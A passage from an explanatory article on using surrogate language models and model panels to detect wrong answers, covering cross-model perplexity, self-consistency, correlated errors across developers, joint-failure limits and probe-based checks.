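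On TriviaQA the main model's own signals were often better. When Mistral-7B answered with a passage and Qwen-7B checked it, Mistral's entropy reached 0.847 and CMP only 0.421. A value below 0.5 means correct answers tended to look more suspicious than wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the two models sharing gaps in their knowledge, since both were right on about 65% of the questions. But Mistral's own perplexity on the same answers was even worse, at 0.301, and shared gaps can't explain that. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that perplexity penalises a correct answer phrased in a way the surrogate would not have chosen, which may be part of the problem.

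### Subtracting the variation within one model

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid the wording problem by comparing meanings. They sample several answers from the main model and from each surrogate, convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity of pairs of lists. Three quantities follow:

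within-model variation = 1 − average similarity between two answers from the main model

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between an answer from the main model and one from a surrogate

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − within-model variation

The subtraction has the same purpose as in mutual information. These invented values show how the quantities behave:

| | Similarity within the main model | Similarity to the surrogates | Within-model variation | Cross-model disagreement | Total |
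|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, surrogates agree | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Consistent, surrogates differ | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Inconsistent | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Self-consistency would accept the answer in the middle row, while the total flags the answers in the lower two rows. Computing the total also doesn't require comparing the main model's answers with one another, because adding the within-model variation back cancels the subtraction.

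Hamidieh and colleagues set three conditions for the surrogates:

- They should cover a range of distinct but plausible answers. A narrow group may all happen to match the main model, and the score then underestimates the uncertainty.
- They should not be near-copies of the main model, because near-copies agree with it even when it is wrong.
- Each should count in proportion to its credibility. Equal weights are suitable only if the surrogates are about equally accurate.

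To meet these conditions, they chose five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They used each in turn as the main model. When they instead made surrogates by adding random noise to the main model's weights, the gains were smaller overall, as the second condition predicts.

The tests covered ten tasks, including question answering, translation, summarising and mathematics. Total uncertainty used two answers from each of five models, and self-consistency used ten from one, so both methods had ten answers. Averaged over the five main models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than self-consistency on every task. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

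| AUROC | Self-consistency | Cross-model disagreement alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Disagreement alone was a poor detector of wrong answers on several tasks and was useful mainly in combination. It was most informative where the main model was most consistent. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and sorted the answers by within-model variation. Wrong answers had higher cross-model disagreement than right ones in both the most consistent third and the most consistent 5%. The difference faded as the main model's answers became more varied, much as Xia and Bouganis found with image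 classifiers.

The signal also works better on tasks with one correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ a great deal, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of error. TruthfulQA has the same problem because many of its questions have several acceptable answers.

These results come from only 100 questions per task. On CoQA and translation, the models were right 91% to 97% of the time, so each AUROC is based on three to nine errors. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because each model made 29 to 42 errors. The researchers also tried two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At those levels, an operator would still miss many errors or get many false alarms.

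### Reading an answer or writing one

A language model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, but it has to write a new text token by token. Reading an answer is therefore much cheaper than writing a long one. Gorbett and Jana compared several checks on pairs in which the surrogate was more accurate than the main model by over five percentage points:

| Check | Extra work per question | MMLU | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
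|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's entropy | Almost none | 0.586 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Surrogate reads the answer (CMP) | One reading pass | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Surrogate judges the answer "correct" or "incorrect" | One reading pass | 0.518 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Surrogate writes its own answer for comparison | One written answer | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Main model writes ten more answers | Ten written answers, grouped by meaning | 0.611 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

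Asking the surrogate directly whether the answer is correct barely beat guessing on two of the three benchmarks. Reading an answer worked almost as well as writing one on MMLU, but MMLU answers are single letters, so reading saves hardly any compute. Reading saves a lot of compute on GSM8K, where solutions run to as many as 256 tokens, but it also loses the most accuracy there.

The 0.898 on GSM8K should also be read with care. Qwen-7B solved 90% of those problems and Llama-1B only 37%, so comparing their answers was close to checking Llama's against the correct ones. An operator who already has Qwen's answer would do better to use it. The reading pass makes more sense as a way to decide which questions to send on to the stronger model. Averaged over every possible share of questions sent on, CMP recovered 80% of the accuracy gap between the two models on MMLU, compared with 55% for the main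 model's entropy and an expected 50% for sending questions at random. On GSM8K, CMP recovered 63% and entropy 58%.

Sampling from several models takes more processor time than drawing the same number of answers from one. On one graphics processor, Hamidieh and colleagues needed 244 seconds for ten TriviaQA answers per question from one model and 392 seconds for two from each of five, because the processor had to load each model in turn. Using five processors cut the wait to about 78 seconds, but total processor time stayed about the same. The extra models provided information that more samples from one model could not. One answer from each of five models gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for 20 answers from the main model.

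The choice between these methods can also depend on access to the models. Cross-model perplexity requires token probabilities from the surrogate, which are available for any model the operator runs, but only text from the main model. Comparing written answers requires only text from both.

### Stronger or similar, same developer or different

On MMLU, a stronger surrogate was no better than one about as accurate as the main model. The correlation between CMP's AUROC and the surrogate's lead in accuracy was 0.12 and not statistically significant. On TriviaQA with a passage, the correlation was 0.63, presumably because a surrogate needs to get the fact right to expose the main model's error.

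Gorbett and Jana never tested a surrogate less accurate than the main model. Comparing written answers seems to work even with a less accurate surrogate. Hamidieh and colleagues found that surrogates of 7 to 9 billion parameters improved on self-consistency for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. But weaker surrogates can also make the estimate worse. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and its total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.63 there, compared with 0.73 for its self-consistency.

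Gorbett and Jana's results only partly support the usual advice to choose a surrogate from another developer because it should make different mistakes. Their MMLU results fit this advice among models of equal size, but several of their best pairs came from one developer. When Llama-1B answered TriviaQA without a passage, CMP reached 0.938 with the larger Llama-3-8B as the surrogate and 0.738 with Qwen-7B. Models from one family may phrase their answers similarly, so that a surprising token more often indicates a wrong fact than unfamiliar wording.

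In their later study of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. With small classifiers applied to the models' internal activations, that rate was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is better to test a candidate surrogate on some labelled questions than to choose it by its developer.

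### Consulting the surrogate only for some questions

Xue and colleagues reduce the cost with a two-stage scheme:

1. Sample ten answers from the main model and measure how much they differ in meaning.
2. If they differ very little, accept the answer. If they differ a lot, flag it.
3. In between, sample ten answers from the surrogate and flag the main model's answer if the two sets differ too much.

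The extra computation, relative to self-consistency alone, is roughly

extra cost = p × (surrogate's parameters / main model's parameters)

where p is the share of questions that reach the surrogate. With a main model of 7 billion parameters and a surrogate of 70 billion, consulting the surrogate every time adds ten times the original cost.

The savings were limited. With Llama-3-70B as the surrogate, the scheme kept 95% of the improvement in AUROC while querying the surrogate on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset. In the example above, even 72% would add 7.2 times the original cost. Keeping 80% of the improvement required querying it on 52% to 63% of questions. The scheme is not fully label-free because setting the thresholds required labelled questions, but thresholds set on one group of questions transferred well to others from the same dataset.

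The more serious weakness is in step 2, which accepts consistent answers without checking them. Hamidieh and colleagues object that confident errors are found among these answers, and that their own signal was strongest there. Ding's figures show that a rule accepting every GPT-4.1 answer with at least 80% agreement would have passed wrong answers in 37% of all cases. Xue and colleagues' fitted threshold might be stricter, but no threshold on self-consistency can catch an error that the main model repeats every time.

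Checking every answer with a method that needs little compute could close this gap. Gorbett and Jana propose using CMP to choose which answers get a more demanding check, such as human review or generating a new answer. Given the results on GSM8K, this two-step approach suits short factual answers better than long calculations.

### Redefined words and long tasks

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) reports a late-2026 test of newer models on a shift that occurs in ordinary office work. Contracts often give a familiar word a special meaning and define it only once. One distribution agreement uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit, while a separate clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model that sees only the reporting clause is likely to apply the usual, broader meaning. This is not covariate shift, because the correct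 reading of the same clause depends on text the model hasn't seen.

When the prompt contained a special definition, GPT-6 Astra followed it 99.8% of the time. Without the definition, it gave wrong answers to 36.5% of questions about redefined common words, compared with 4.2% for words used in their usual sense. The corresponding error rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash were 44.2% and 14.8%. Across all types of word, 41% of DeepSeek's errors recurred in all ten samples. On the redefined words, disagreement among its samples detected errors with an AUROC of 0.557, and its stated confidence did worse than chance.

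Wu and Xiao had Qwen2.5-7B answer the same questions as the two main models and used its lack of confidence to predict their errors on redefined words. This was barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.537 and 0.523. Like CME on a one-token answer, this score ignores what the main model said, so comparing the answers might work better. The improvement would be limited, because DeepSeek was also wrong on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. A comparison would flag the other 22%, plus any on which they picked different wrong options.

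Supplying the missing text worked far better than any of these signals. The original definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%, while a definition DeepSeek wrote from general knowledge raised it only to 71%. In real contracts, adding definitions fixed about half of GPT-5.6's errors and introduced some new ones. The exact rates are uncertain because language models drafted most of the questions and answer keys, and the source does not support some of the answers. A surrogate that reads the same incomplete passage lacks the same information. Wu and Xiao did not test giving the surrogate the whole contract, which would be like giving a car's second system a different sensor.

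Two correct programs for a long task can have entirely different code, so *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) compares what the programs do. In a project that used language models to translate software, engineers tried a second model because of cost, and its translation of one unit behaved differently from the one they had already accepted. The accepted translation was wrong, and nothing had flagged it before. This is a single case with no error rates. Because both versions may satisfy the requirements, the paper treats such a difference only as a reason to investigate and relies on stronger evidence, such as verified test results, to settle which one is right.

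## Language models that agree on the same wrong answer

Comparing two language models can reveal an error only if their answers differ. Several large studies have measured how often two models give the same wrong answer.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the recorded answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

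| When both models are wrong | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer, if each picked a wrong option at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that match more often than that | 97.5% | 100% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models that err independently can still agree more often than if they picked wrong options at random. Suppose one of the three wrong options attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. When two such models are both wrong, their answers match 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time. The 60% on HELM therefore doesn't prove that the models learned the same mistakes from the same text. Whatever the cause, comparing a typical pair's answers on HELM would give no warning on 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

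Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair of models match more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 percentage points more often, while having the same developer added 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same accuracy advantage added 5 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. A surrogate from another developer is therefore somewhat less likely to repeat the main model's wrong answers, but two strong models from different developers may still match more often than two weak ones from the same developer.

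Choosing models from different developers also doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. An operator who paired them for variety would have gained almost nothing.

### Similarity grows with capability

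Two accurate models agree often because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to account for accuracy. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapt the error consistency κ that Geirhos and colleagues used for image classifiers. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. If two models each give the correct option 90% on average on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%. An observed agreement of 88% would give a similarity of (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.36.

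Goel and colleagues report that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, which fits the effect of accuracy on HELM. The questions may explain part of this trend. As models improve, they stop failing on ordinary questions, so a larger share of their remaining errors falls on questions with a misleading option or a faulty answer key. Any two good models would tend to give the same answer to those questions.

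Similarity also affects a surrogate that grades an answer instead of writing its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

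### A vote of 15 models on Colombian law

A test from October 2026 shows the same problem in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper gives no chance level for this figure, and it may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which describes pairs of models.

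| Answer to each question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |

The vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model. But if the 15 models had made independent errors at their average rate, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The vote was also less accurate than the best model, which many weaker models could outvote.

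At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answer. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions.

### Confident errors that recur across developers

Another developer's model can expose a wrong answer that the first model repeats in every sample, but only if it answers differently. As the previous section described, Ding found that 48% of GPT-4.1's answers on GPQA were wrong even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. The students who ran this audit wrote their own prompts, and for 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them, so changing the prompt evidently didn't remove these errors.

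Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Anthropic models on 46 of the same questions. The chance level in the table accounts for each model's preference for certain option letters.

| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

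The excess is statistically clear for the first two models but not for Opus. On average, GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also repeated these shared wrong answers in most of their samples, so neither self-consistency nor a comparison across developers would have flagged many of them. The numbers are small. The main audit also used only the GPT-4.1 family, which is now well behind the best models, so the exact rates may be different today.

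### The joint-failure ceiling

Adding more models gives each question more chances of a correct answer, but it can't help when every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, turns this into a limit on any system that picks one of its models' answers, whether by a vote or with a router that sends each question to one model. If all the models are wrong, whatever the system picks is wrong too. So

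accuracy ≤ 1 − joint-failure rate

where the joint-failure rate is the share of questions on which every model fails. The greatest possible gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus the joint-failure rate. A system that writes a new answer from the models' drafts could in principle exceed the limit.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. The best single model was right on 83.6%, so perfect selection, which picks a correct model for each problem whenever there is one, would have added 11.2 points and reached 94.8%. Real routers, which choose a model for each question, may achieve little of that gain. On an easier mix of questions with 15 models, perfect selection would have added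 4.4 points, but the four routers Chen tested gained almost nothing. One of them, a language model given a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best overall model.

The correlations between pairs of models predict less than half of the 5.2% under the standard calculation. This calculation assumes that each model has a hidden score on each question and fails when the score drops below a cutoff. It sets the correlations between these scores to match how often pairs of models fail together, then works out how often all 67 models would fail at once. Chen's estimate was 2.1% with one correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair.

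The observed rate is about 2.5 times the first estimate, but it is based on only 17 events. The 95% confidence interval for the joint-failure rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.4. Using the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers (0.53) instead of the correlation between hidden scores (0.78) is an easy mistake that lowers the predicted rate to 0.16% and raises the ratio to 32.

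Chen counts a problem as a joint failure whether or not the models' wrong answers match. If 67 models fail on a mathematics problem, they may give many different numbers, and a monitor would flag that disagreement. The joint-failure rate is therefore an upper limit on how often all the models give the same wrong answer.

The rate of joint failure also depends on the question format. On the multiple-choice version of GPQA, Chen found that none of the 130 questions defeated all 52 models. When 18 models had to answer without seeing any options, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference, since 52 random guesses among four options would all miss only about once in three million tries. Five language models graded the free-form answers, and the joint failure rate ranges from 3.8% if one grader's approval is enough to count an answer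 as correct to 24.1% if all five must approve.

### Why pairs of models don't determine the joint rate

The calculation from pairs can be wrong because the same pairwise errors can occur with very different joint failures. A proof in Chen's paper uses an example with three models, A, B and C. The table restates this example as two groups of four equally common questions.

| Question | Wrong models, first group | Wrong models, second group |
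|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one. Since 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, every pair has an error correlation of zero. But all three models are wrong together on none of the questions in the first group and on a quarter of them in the second. If the errors were fully independent, all three would be wrong together on 1/8 of the questions.

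Suppose these are yes/no questions and a monitor accepts an answer only when all three models agree. In both groups, the models agree only on question 1, but all three are right in the first group and wrong in the second. An operator who had measured every pairwise correlation could not tell the two groups apart.

The calculation from hidden scores probably underestimates joint failure in large pools because there is a small set of questions that every model gets wrong. If that set is 5% of questions and the models otherwise err independently, the joint-failure rate stays at or above 5% however many models are added, while the calculated rate keeps falling towards zero. In Chen's data, the two rates matched for pairs of models and diverged as the pool grew. The joint-failure rate can be estimated directly by labelling a sample of questions and counting how often every model fails.

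### Nine judges with about two votes

Pairwise correlation still gives a useful rough idea of how much an extra model adds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. For k judges, the effective number of independent votes is

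effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

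The results also show what happens if a monitor accepts only unanimous answers:

| | Items | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agree | 319 | 9.1% |
| At least one disagrees | 681 | 36.9% |

Disagreement among the nine judges did help predict errors. The majority was wrong four times as often when the judges split as when they all agreed, and only 29 of its roughly 280 errors were unanimous. But the judges split on more than two thirds of the items, and their unanimous answers were still wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. Unanimity was about as reliable as agreement between two judges of the same average accuracy whose errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two such judges would be wrong on about 10% of the items on which they agreed.

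All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. They all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22.

Neither choosing judges from different developers nor asking for more reasoning solved the problem. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. When the judges wrote out their reasoning first, the average correlation rose to 0.456. Kohli estimates that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, which suggests that people's mistakes overlap less than the models' do.

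### What two models accept together

Gorbett and colleagues studied panels of two models that judge whether the same claim is true. They tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. They obtained each model's verdict both from its probability of answering "yes" and from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

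If an error appears in a model's answer but not in its activations, probes should reveal it. Probes reduced false agreement. The table splits the average rate into the two parts of the formula from the first section, with both methods set to accept the same number of claims.

| Share of false claims that both models accept | Models' own answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
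| Added by error correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first row. The probes were more accurate than the answers, but their errors overlapped at least as much.

The same split explains why pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed false agreement. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only families with more than one model, so that average accuracy was similar, the correlated part fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims. The independent part rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, so the total dropped by only about one percentage point, and with a second type of probe it didn't drop at all.

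The share of jointly accepted claims that are false matters more to an operator. For the models' own answers, corrected for a tendency to say "yes", this share ranged from 8% to 37% for the typical pair of models across three datasets. It was below 3% on a fourth dataset, which contained short factual statements such as comparisons of numbers.

### A minimum that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires labels, but pairs of opposite claims can reveal part of it without them. For example, Gorbett and colleagues pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

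Gorbett and colleagues illustrate the floor with 100 such pairs. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its verdicts are consistent with each other but both wrong. If the two models accepted a common claim in 90 of the 100 pairs, the floor on the share of those agreements that include a shared error would be 6/90, or 6.7%. The actual share would be 10/90, or 11.1%.

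| Verdict on the true claim | Verdict on the false claim | What the two verdicts show without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | No contradiction |
| Accept | Accept | An error |
| Reject | Accept | No contradiction |

Without knowing which claim is true, no one can tell the first and third rows apart. Further analysis of the verdicts can't help, because they would be the same if the truth of the two claims were swapped. Without labels, the only guaranteed upper limit on the rate of false agreement is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

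The share of shared errors that the floor catches depends on the kind of errors the models make. It caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' own answers, largely because many models tended to say "yes" to everything. After the correction for that tendency, it caught 30% to 78%. It did worst with probes trained on both claims of each pair, which had learned to give consistent verdicts. For one type of probe on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the floor caught only 5% of the shared errors, while in 73% both probes got both claims in the pair wrong. Training a model to avoid contradictions can therefore bring the floor close to zero while many shared errors remain.

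The guarantee also requires that exactly one claim in each pair is true. The benchmarks made such pairs easy to build, but a deployed system would have to write its own. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is safe for adults" may both be true, so a model that accepts both may be right.

### Finding the shared errors

The floor estimates how common shared errors are, but an operator also needs to know which agreed answers to check. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of both models to rank the claims that both probes had accepted. When trained and tested on claims from the same dataset, the detector had an AUROC of 0.82. Between 31% and 48% of the claims it ranked in the top tenth were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly chosen claims.

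The detector is least reliable under distribution shift, when operators need it most. On datasets it hadn't seen, its average AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the type of probe. For one type of probe, 67 of 428 combinations scored below chance, so in those cases reviewing the top-ranked claims would have been worse than picking claims at random.

It also doesn't seem to find anything specific to shared errors. A detector that read only the better of the two models did slightly better than one that read both. The best way to find false claims that two weaker probes both accepted was to use a stronger probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, which found them with an AUROC of 0.90.

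A simpler score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It takes the less confident of the two probes and measures how close it came to rejecting the claim. The score reached an AUROC of 0.77 with one type of probe and 0.71 with the other, better than the detector did on new datasets. An operator could send disagreements to a reviewer first, then, if time remains, the claims the models agree on with the lowest confidence. But this ranking puts claims that both models confidently get wrong last, and it requires access to the models' activations, which most commercial developers don't provide.

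### Why models choose the same wrong answer

Sometimes models agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of these, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When nearly all models choose the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be worth checking.

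Faulty keys probably don't explain most of the overlap. All 37 models failed on only 160 questions, while the median pair of models both failed on about 4,600, though not always with the same wrong answer. Even if all 160 keys were faulty, a typical pair would still have failed together on more than 4,000 other questions. Bradley also considers such faults exceptional. Gorbett and colleagues found correlated errors on their short factual statements too, where labels are almost never wrong. A few faulty keys matter more when joint failures are rare. If the keys were faulty for five of Chen's 17 joint failures on MATH-500, the rate would fall from 5.2% to 3.6%.

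There is more direct evidence that some wrong options attract models. Bradley removed the passages from nine reading questions and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three questions, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. It often strongly favoured one option even when the prompt contained only the options. In the Colombian test, models tended to pick a concrete option when the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above". Kohli's judges also favoured one label. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

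Some of this preference is for an option's position rather than its content. After Ding shuffled the options, a smaller version of GPT-4.1 still chose "D" only about 16% of the time, when 25% would be expected. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though this drop is uncertain because there were only 48 questions. An operator can partly counter such habits by giving the surrogate the options in a different order. Free-form questions remove the options altogether, but Chen's results on GPQA show that the models can still all fail.

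The usual explanation is that developers train their models on much of the same text. This is plausible and fits the higher agreement among models that share a developer or an architecture, but the evidence is indirect. None of these studies trained models on different text to see whether their errors would differ, and most developers keep their training data secret. A competing explanation is that the same questions are hard for all the models. Kohli found that this shared difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which can miss questions that are easy for people and hard for every model.

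Models can also lack the same information. Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions were about a 2014 resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt, and at most one of the 15 models answered each correctly. Another question depended on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues believe was too recent for the training data, and only one model answered it correctly. New rulings are a typical distribution shift for a legal assistant. Every model trained before a ruling is likely to apply the old law, so adding another one to the panel would mostly add another vote for the outdated answer. Giving one model the text of the ruling would be more likely to produce a useful disagreement.
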